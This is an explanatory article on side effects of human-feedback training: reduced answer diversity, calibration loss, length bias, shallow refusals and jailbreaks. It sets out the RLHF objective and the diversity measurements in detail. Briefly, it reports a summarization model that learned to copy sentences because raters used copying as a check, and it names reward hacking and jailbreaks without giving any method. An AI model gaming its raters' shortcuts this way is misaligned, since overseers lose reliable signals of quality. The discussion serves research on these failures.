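# Failures of human-feedback training that alignment theory before 2017 did not forecast

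## What is feedback training, and what would count as having forecast its failures?

Feedback training adjusts a language model according to human judgements of its answers. Developers show people two or more answers to the same request, ask which is best, and train the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI named as its training method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022. RLHF is part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with starting modern post-training.

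The method made models much more useful. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 and found that people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. It also had side effects. Five of them are hard to find in pre-2017 writing on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend:

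- Trained models give less varied answers, and in the severe case, mode collapse, repeated requests get nearly the same reply.
- Their calibration gets worse, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less closely than it did before the training.
- Their answers grow longer without a matching gain in content, which researchers call length bias.
- Their refusals of harmful requests rest almost wholly on the first few tokens of the reply, a token being the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step.
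- Users can get round those refusals with specially written inputs, known as jailbreaks.

At least one of these failures, length bias, surprised practitioners. Lambert lists it among the unexpected challenges of RLHF. Whether theorists should have been surprised depends partly on what the older texts contain and partly on how the training works. If a failure follows from the mathematics in three lines, somebody could have derived it in advance.

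### The training pipeline

Feedback training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Lambert gave the base model Llama 3.1 405B Base the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

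Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that change in format. People write example answers, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and they used a screening test to select their team of about 40 contractors.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare, so the 33,000 prompts in this stage produced a lot of data. Developers ask for comparisons because people find absolute scores hard to give. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed that their raters could not assign fine-grained numbers consistently. Comparisons are noisy too. Any two of OpenAI's contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

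A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It gives every answer a single number, the reward, and the standard way to connect rewards with choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The probability of choosing an answer depends only on the gap between the rewards. Raters split evenly when the gap is zero and choose the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time when the gap is one. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings determines each player's chance of winning. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

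The scores reflect everything that influenced the raters, including bad reasons. The formula also overstates how reliable raters are, because it gives mistakes a near-zero probability when the gap between two scores is large. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, corrected for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

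In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each complete answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any labels in this stage, so the model learned about human preferences only through the reward model.

### The objective and its solution

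Left to maximise reward alone, the model goes wrong quickly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best policy under a pure reward objective puts all its probability on the single top-scoring answer, and that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. The quantity they maximise is

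average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. π is the model in training, represented by the probability it gives to each possible answer, and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, usually the SFT model. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability π gives an answer to the probability π₀ gives it, averaged over answers that π writes. Identical models have a KL of zero. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of KL, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point.

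Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It rewards the model for varying its answers, and it keeps the model's texts similar to those the reward model was trained on. It also kept the text coherent and on topic in their task of continuing a story in a given style, where the raters judged only style.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

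The trained probability of an answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers to x, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, the objective can be rearranged as a constant minus β times the KL distance between π and this distribution. A KL distance is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when they are equal. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

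An example with two answers shows how strongly β matters. Suppose a user wants a name for a grey cat, and the starting model offers "Smoky" 30% of the time and "Ash" 70%. Six raters in ten prefer Smoky. By the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of Smoky by 1.5, and its share rises to 39%. If β is 10, its share rises only to 31%. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model answers Smoky 96% of the time, even though only six raters in ten prefer it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that post-training can turn a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference in the model.

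Real training runs only approximate the solution. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often changes little in practice compared with stopping training early. So the formula is a good guide to the direction in which training pushes a model, but a poor guide to how far a given model has moved from its starting point.

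Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the formula backwards. If rewards determine the trained probabilities, then the trained probabilities also reveal the rewards:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) takes a lot of computation because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. This leaves a formula for the raters' choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities. DPO uses it to fit the model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the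 model currently has in the wrong order. DPO can therefore help diagnose failures, because a failure that follows from the objective should also occur under DPO, while one that comes from a faulty reward model or an unstable learning algorithm need not.

Current recipes have more stages than these. Lambert describes 2026 recipes that add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and then merge several specialised models into one. The developers of the leading models do not publish full details. Odd behaviour in a finished chatbot is therefore weak evidence about feedback training. Experiments that compare the same model before and after a single stage provide better evidence.

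### From Atari games to chatbots

The method in its modern form dates from June 2017. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip looked better. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, though nobody knew how to write a reward for that by hand. They were mainly scaling up an idea that was already several years old, learning a reward from human ratings or rankings. Lambert traces that idea to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions as it went along.

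In September 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make its prose more cheerful or more descriptive. Training it to summarize articles took 60,000, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. Raters preferred these copies even to summaries written by humans. One explanation the researchers offered was that some raters checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, in which case the model had learned the raters' shortcut. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) developed the method further using summaries of Reddit posts, and in March 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a wide range of instructions. The faults they still saw in their model included "long hedging answers to simple questions".

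Alignment theory before 2017 worried mainly about a capable agent with a badly specified goal. If people write down an objective that omits something they care about, then the better the agent pursues it, the more harm the omission does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned this worry into five research problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Human feedback entered the discussion as a partial remedy. Christiano and colleagues presented their method as a way to tell agents what people actually want. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*, so some of the people best placed to predict the side effects of feedback training were also inventing it.

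### Scoring the older literature

A text counts as a forecast only if it dates from before 1 January 2017 and names the behaviour, or derives it, as a result of training on human judgements. A near miss is a text from the same period that describes the mechanism or a similar behaviour but does not connect it to such training. The cut-off falls five months before the 2017 paper, so no author could have been describing its results. Small experiments with human ratings already existed by then, so authors had some basis for a forecast.

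For example, an author in 2015 would have forecast padding by arguing that people who compare two answers tend to pick the longer one, so a system trained on their choices would learn to pad. If the author had remarked only that examiners give long essays better marks, that would be a near miss.

Some warnings are too general to count as forecasts of a particular failure. For example, it is true that a system that optimises a stand-in for what we want will exploit the flaws in the stand-in, and each of the five failures can look like an instance of this. But the warning would have fitted just as well if feedback training had produced terse models, or timid ones that doubted every correct answer. A reader in 2016 could not have used it to predict which way the behaviour would move, so it earns credit only for identifying the general danger. It is reasonable to give general warnings more credit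 than this, and anyone who does will judge the earlier theorists more kindly.

Hindsight makes this worse, because once a reader knows that chatbots ramble, old remarks about judges being impressed by a show of effort start to look like predictions. Counting a remark as a forecast only if its author linked it to training partly guards against that, but someone still has to decide how explicit the link must be.

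A standard can also be too strict. Nobody in 2016 had a chat assistant that refused requests, so a rule that required a forecast to mention the first tokens of a refusal would decide in advance that the failure was not forecast. An abstract derivation therefore counts as a forecast if its steps actually lead to the behaviour. Silence in the best-known texts is only weak evidence that nobody forecast a failure. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, judged that language models raise many new problems that earlier surveys, including *Concrete Problems*, do not discuss. But surveys are selective, and much early alignment thinking appeared in blog posts and forum comments that no survey covered.

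## How much variety do models lose in post-training, and at which stage?

A base model given the same request many times produces many different answers, but after post-training its answers are much more alike. Users noticed this in 2022 and blamed RLHF, partly because they were wrong about how OpenAI had trained the model they were using.

### Random numbers and wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 LessWrong post by a researcher who writes as janus, compared davinci, a base version of GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a post-trained version. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 leaned towards the highest number.

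Other replies were just as rigid. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied that there was no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%, so repeated requests produced almost the same text. When janus rewrote the reply's second sentence to mention people who mistake shadows for substance, the model continued from there but still ended with the same line, word for word, about individuals deciding for themselves whether bugs are real. A story about a lawyer acting for a Google chatbot was similarly rigid, with the narrator walking out almost as soon as it began. janus found this more puzzling than the reply about bugs, because OpenAI's training data is unlikely to have contained many such stories.

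Raising the temperature did not restore the lost variety. Temperature divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. At 1.4 the replies barely changed. At 1.9 they stayed close to the usual template until they turned into nonsense.

ChatGPT, which came out the same month, behaved similarly. Researchers who collected 1,008 jokes from it in 2023 found that over 90% were the same 25 jokes.

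In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF. Within two weeks janus published a correction, saying that several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI later said it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven. Human judgements had therefore shaped the model, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

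The post did include examples of collapse under reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano had told janus about a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story it continued ended at a wedding party. At least once, it cut off the story it was given with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, published a reply in March 2023. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had actually trained with RLHF, and found that the preference for 97 disappeared. Across four number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens, than the trained models. The story about the lawyer did not separate the models either,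 since the base model, davinci, also had somebody leave in six of ten attempts. However, that test used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more predictable.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that entropy per token could miss a loss of variety. A model whose stories all end in a wedding may still vary widely in its wording. Branwen suggested comparing the meanings of whole answers. The reply's author had already tried that, but the tool gave large distances between plainly similar answers.

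### Measuring variety

Suppose a user asks three times for something to do at the weekend. One model replies "Take a walk", "Go strolling outdoors" and "Try wandering outside". All nine words are different, but the replies suggest the same activity. Another model suggests three different activities with only five distinct words, replying "Learn to swim", "Learn to weld" and "Learn to knit".

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used four measures to assess these separately. Their measure of wording counts distinct words and short word sequences, and corrects for length because longer texts contain more of them. By this measure, the walking model would be the more varied of the two.

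For meaning, they used a network that turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is

1 − average similarity between the embeddings of two answers

taken over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. It is near zero when all the answers mean the same thing and near one when they have little in common.

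The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of answers. If three of four answers are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the λs are simply the two groups' shares, 3/4 and 1/4, and the score is about 1.75. The score for four answers ranges from 1 if all are identical to 4 if all are unrelated.

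The last measure uses a classifier that judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Scores above one mean the answers contradict each other more than they agree.

Training can increase the variety of a model's meaning while reducing the variety of its wording, or do the reverse. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model trained on human-written comments to comment on essays. The training gave it a wider range of teaching strategies but a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary within each one. It also used questions more often than the human commenters did, in 41.5% of its comments against 27% of theirs. Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of variety, since two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in phrasing but share a strategy. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) is about this difference between phrasing and strategy.

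### The stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues applied their measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released saved versions of the model from after each stage of training, so outsiders can see where variety disappears. The study covered 13 of these checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarizing news, writing stories and discussing contested questions. For most tasks, the researchers used 500 prompts and generated 16 answers to each.

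The checkpoints belong to three lines that start from one base model:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- Instruct answers directly. Its developers started from Think's SFT checkpoint and gave it another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then went through DPO and reinforcement learning as well.
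- RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO. Its six models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
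| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think model's loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The Instruct model has a smaller figure for SFT, but it began that stage from a checkpoint that had already fallen to 38% of the base model's variety. The extra round of SFT raised it to 62%, and DPO then reversed most of that gain. In this family, SFT therefore caused the largest loss of variety but also restored some of it.

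Karouzos and colleagues think the number of sources explains the difference, because a model that imitates two closely related teachers learns a narrow range of answers. This is plausible, but they did not vary the number of teachers while holding everything else fixed. The two SFT datasets also differ in content and format, and any further training might restore some variety to a model that has already collapsed.

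The stage that removes the most variety also depends on the task. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will do, Instruct lost 9% of its variety at SFT and 63% at DPO. On HumanEval, where it writes short programs, it lost 73% at SFT and 4% at DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO increased Instruct's variety by 21 points and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37 points.

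The RL-Zero models had changed much less than Think and Instruct, so their 93% is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning without SFT than it looks. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

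The finished models have little variety left. The base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones on average, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, Think's figure was 1.3, roughly what fifteen identical answers and one unrelated answer would score. For stories, Think's figure fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Over the same stages, its score for varied wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the wording varied much more while the stories themselves became more alike.

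On prompts about contested topics, the finished Think and Instruct models both lost 78% of their variety, one of the largest losses. Think's answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or just inconsistency.

They also tested whether Think's written reasoning was causing it to converge on one answer. Suppressing the reasoning made the answers no more varied on most tasks, although accuracy fell sharply. They concluded that the narrowing lies in the model's weights and that users cannot undo it by turning the reasoning off. Their figures for summaries fit this conclusion less well. On Reddit posts, Think's score for variety of meaning doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without the reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. The share of its summaries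 that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 12.5%, so some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A model's answers become less varied when it makes fewer mistakes, and that loss is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements on six tasks with checkable answers, counting only the correct ones. If variety falls as much among correct answers as among all answers, the model has also narrowed the range of correct answers it gives, but if it hardly falls, training has mostly removed errors.

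The share of the loss that remained among correct answers varied widely by task. It was 83% for following precise formatting instructions and 57% to 64% for mathematics. In programming, it was 38% on MBPP, a set of basic problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The programming figures depend on the measure, though. When the researchers compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their embeddings, the average distance between programs fell substantially, from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

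Variety among answers can be used to improve accuracy, commonly by drawing many answers and taking the most frequent one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by less than half a point. Think was still far more accurate, so for this purpose the loss of variety was worthwhile. But on HumanEval, Instruct solved fewer problems than Think with one attempt (81% against 88%) and more with 16 (98% against 96%). On questions built around popular misconceptions, voting lowered accuracy because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

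Developers want some narrowing. A user who asks whether something is true is better off hearing "probably" every time than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared models' answers with the range of text available for training and found both desirable and undesirable narrowing. Models produced efficient code more often than the training data would suggest, but they also wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers.

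### What other comparisons found

The idea that RLHF in particular destroys variety owes a lot to a 2023 study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared SFT with RLHF on two base models and two kinds of task, and found that RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar inputs but gave less varied output. They measured variety among answers to the same prompt and also across answers to different prompts, which resemble one another when a model has one style for everything. The evidence for lost variety is weaker than the study's reputation suggests, because RLHF clearly reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in the instruction-following task, which is closer to what chatbots do.

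O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, examined each stage of the pipeline using a series of models they had trained under controlled conditions. They measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This may partly explain why janus and Conjecture disagreed, since Conjecture had measured only next-token predictions.

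Another study of OpenAI's models supports janus's general impression. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three of them and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write as different authors. But OpenAI changed several things between versions, so we can't tell from the stories which change caused the decline.

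More recent work has confirmed the overall loss but has not settled which stage causes it. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that models of many families and sizes give very uniform answers. West and Potts reported the result stated in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025). *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested preregistered predictions using ten answers to each of 300 prompts after every stage of one pipeline. Variety fell at each of the three stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In Olmo 3's Think line, however, it had risen slightly at that last stage. Pipelines differ too much for a single rule about stages to hold.

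### Narrow defaults and lost abilities

All these measurements cover what a model does by default. A cooking assistant that first suggests a meat dish does no harm if it switches as soon as the user mentions being vegan. Dierking and colleagues tested whether post-training also damages this ability to switch.

Researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each option expressed one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained three models with SFT to choose one side, and repeated the experiment with DPO on one of the models and with RLHF on another. Then they asked the models new questions, either neutrally or with an instruction to answer from a given side.

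Under SFT, the models soon chose the side they were trained on for nearly all neutral questions. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. The same happened under DPO and RLHF, and it was worse when the KL penalty was weaker. The models kept the ability to take the other side longer in free-form answers than in multiple choice, but this ability declined there too.

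A model might fail here because it will not give the requested answer or because it cannot tell which answer that is. To find out, the researchers asked the models which of two options expressed, say, collectivism. Models that failed to follow the instruction usually failed this simpler test too. A little training on these recognition questions raised Llama-3.1's ability both to recognize the requested answer and to give it from near zero to over 90%, and left its default mostly unchanged. The two kinds of question were worded similarly, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that developers can give a model a firm default without making it unable to answer differently on request.

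The experiment pushes much harder in one direction than ordinary post-training does, because in most runs every training label favoured the same side. It shows that standard methods can take away a model's ability to adopt another view, but not how much of that ability commercial chatbots have lost.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a related gap in GPT-4o. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A all 200 times they asked. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model sampled and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

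The old test of asking a model for a random number also still reveals low variety. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. When 42 was forbidden, it chose 37 in 52% of requests.

These results explain why janus could not restore variety by raising the temperature. On some tasks, the logarithms of the two highest probabilities differed by more than 14. For a 70/30 split, they would differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Temperature divides the difference, so reducing it that far would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

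Jang and colleagues were mainly concerned with researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents. When they gave GPT-4o a description of a person and asked the same opinion question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the pairs of description and question. Asking the model directly how the public would answer cut the error against real surveys from 0.46 to 0.22.

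### Is human feedback the cause?

Jang and colleagues also measured the sampling error at each stage of OLMo-2, an earlier Olmo family. It rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a version of Mistral whose developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF. Further training does not always increase the error, because a Qwen model trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary text, much of it code, sampled as well as before.

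SFT can reduce the variety of a model's outputs even without preference training. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared moderate and excessive amounts of SFT on mathematics. Excessive SFT cut the entropy of next-token predictions from 0.184 to 0.024. First-attempt accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and the benefit of extra attempts shrank from 15.3 points to 11.2.

But SFT does not have to narrow a model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question match. They began with four models that already had post-training. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in the same demographic group. On programming problems, two of the four wrote more varied programs than human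 programmers did.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the typical rate of matching answers was within 10% of the human rate for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on very little data could widen the gap, and one model that started near the human level lost more than half its variety before recovering. On the programming problems, fine-tuning moved the models closer to the human level, whether they had started above or below it.

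Their mathematics explains why this should happen. The model's rate of matching answers can differ from the human rate by at most the square root of the KL distance from the human distribution to the model's. If that distance is 0.01, the two rates differ by at most 0.1. SFT reduces the distance to whatever distribution the examples came from, so enough examples from a varied population should produce a varied model. By the same reasoning, two similar teachers should produce a narrow one, as in Think. RLHF and DPO have no such protection because they train the model to give answers that raters prefer, not to reproduce the range of answers people give.

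The Olmo 3 results are therefore weak evidence about human feedback. Other models wrote Think's SFT examples. The DPO pairs contrasted a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, and Instruct also used comparisons judged by a GPT model. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a computer could check. Human preferences may have entered indirectly, since GPT-4 had been through RLHF before it supplied examples for Instruct. Similarly, earlier trained models wrote most of the outputs that raters scored for text-davinci-002. A model that imitates such text can inherit narrowness from another model's feedback training, and outsiders have no good way to measure how much of its narrowness was inherited.

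Lost variety is more accurately described as a failure of post-training, with human feedback as one cause. Some of the loss comes from imitating too few teachers, which a theorist in 2015 who thought only about human judgements would have had little reason to foresee. The loss that preference training adds would have been easier to foresee, because the objective itself tends to reduce variety and raters tend to favour familiar answers.

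## What makes the variety disappear?

Preference training would narrow a model's answers even if raters had no bias and reward models made no mistakes. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that with common settings, training that reached its objective exactly would often produce a model that puts almost all its probability on one kind of answer.

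### Small gaps in reward

The exact solution to the objective fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers to the same prompt:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose A and B start out equally likely and A's reward is 0.1 higher. If β is 0.1, A ends up about 2.7 times as likely as B. If β is 0.01, A ends up about 22,000 times as likely. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the ratio is a number with 44 digits.

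Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.1 means raters choose A only 52.5% of the time. The value of β means little by itself, though, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution but concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. That is true, but the probability can be too small to be of much use to users. Someone who asked for 16 answers a day would wait almost four years, on average, to see an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,000.

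When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and the ratio of their probabilities does not change, whatever the value of β. This is usual in training on mathematics, where every correct solution earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. If the starting model uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, the perfectly trained model will too. Its answers still become less varied overall, because the wrong ones lose probability.

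In the remaining case, the starting model rarely gives the better answer. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, an answer with a reward of 1.0 starts out about a seventh as likely as an answer with a reward of 0.75. After training, the two are equally likely only if β is about 0.13. If β is larger, the familiar answer remains more likely, and if it is smaller, the better answer becomes more likely. When there are many answers with different rewards and starting probabilities, no single β will make them all equally likely.

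Other researchers blame the form of the KL penalty. The standard penalty averages over answers that the trained model writes, so an answer that the model has stopped writing drops out of the average. A penalty that averaged over the starting model's answers would penalize each omission. GX-Chen and colleagues found that this reversed penalty can also lead to narrow solutions, and that its strength matters more than its direction. By contrast, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that a penalty of this reversed kind preserved a broad range of solutions in mathematics and database queries, and raised success rates for both single and multiple attempts. The two results may be compatible, since GX-Chen and colleagues analyzed the end point of training, which Li and colleagues' models may not have reached.

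### Frequent answers pull ahead

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model lost more variety than their formula predicts. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both numbers equally. The balance between 1 and 2 should not have changed under the formula, but the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the ordinary training runs. That number was usually 1, which the starting model had already favoured.

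Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this can happen. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected return, which is the average reward over the answers that a model gives. An answer's contribution to that average is its reward times its probability, so training adjusts common answers more than rare ones. For a simplified model that chooses directly from a fixed set of outcomes, they derive

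rate of change of log(p(A) / p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

Here p is an outcome's current probability. Its advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a model tells joke A 60% of the time, joke B 30% of the time, and talks nonsense the other 10%. Each joke gets a reward of 1 and nonsense gets 0, so the average reward is 0.9 and each joke has an advantage of 0.1. The expected update to each joke's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.06 for A and 0.03 for B. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, even though the raters like them equally. As A's share grows, its updates become larger compared with B's.

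Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even though a KL penalty works against it. Their equation supports a weaker claim. If the model stopped producing nonsense, both advantages would be zero and the balance between the jokes would stop changing. The equation also omits the KL penalty. With the penalty, the objective has a solution in which equally good answers keep their original ratio. When β is small, however, the pull towards that solution is weak, and one answer can gain a large lead in the meantime. This would explain the runs that ended with only one number, since many replies were still wrong early in training and one number could get ahead.

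### Raters prefer familiar text

The objective magnifies differences in reward, but that does not explain why one acceptable joke should earn more than another. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters systematically favour conventional text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to process. If raters behave the same way, they will favour a familiar answer over an equally good but less familiar one.

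To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. As a measure of how typical each answer was, they took the probability that a base model gave its text. They then fitted the formula

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π₀(y|x) + noise

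where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5. Both were far above zero, so among equally correct answers raters found the more predictable ones more helpful.

Putting this reward into the exact solution gives the effect on the trained model. The typicality term contributes exp(α × log π₀/β), which is the same as π₀ raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the π₀ that is already there gives

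π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is positive, then γ is greater than one and training sharpens the starting model's preferences, even among answers of equal real quality. Suppose three equally good poems start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. If γ is 10, the first poem gets more than 99%.

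More data does not fix the problem because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, even a reward model that estimates raters' preferences perfectly will fully reproduce their bias.

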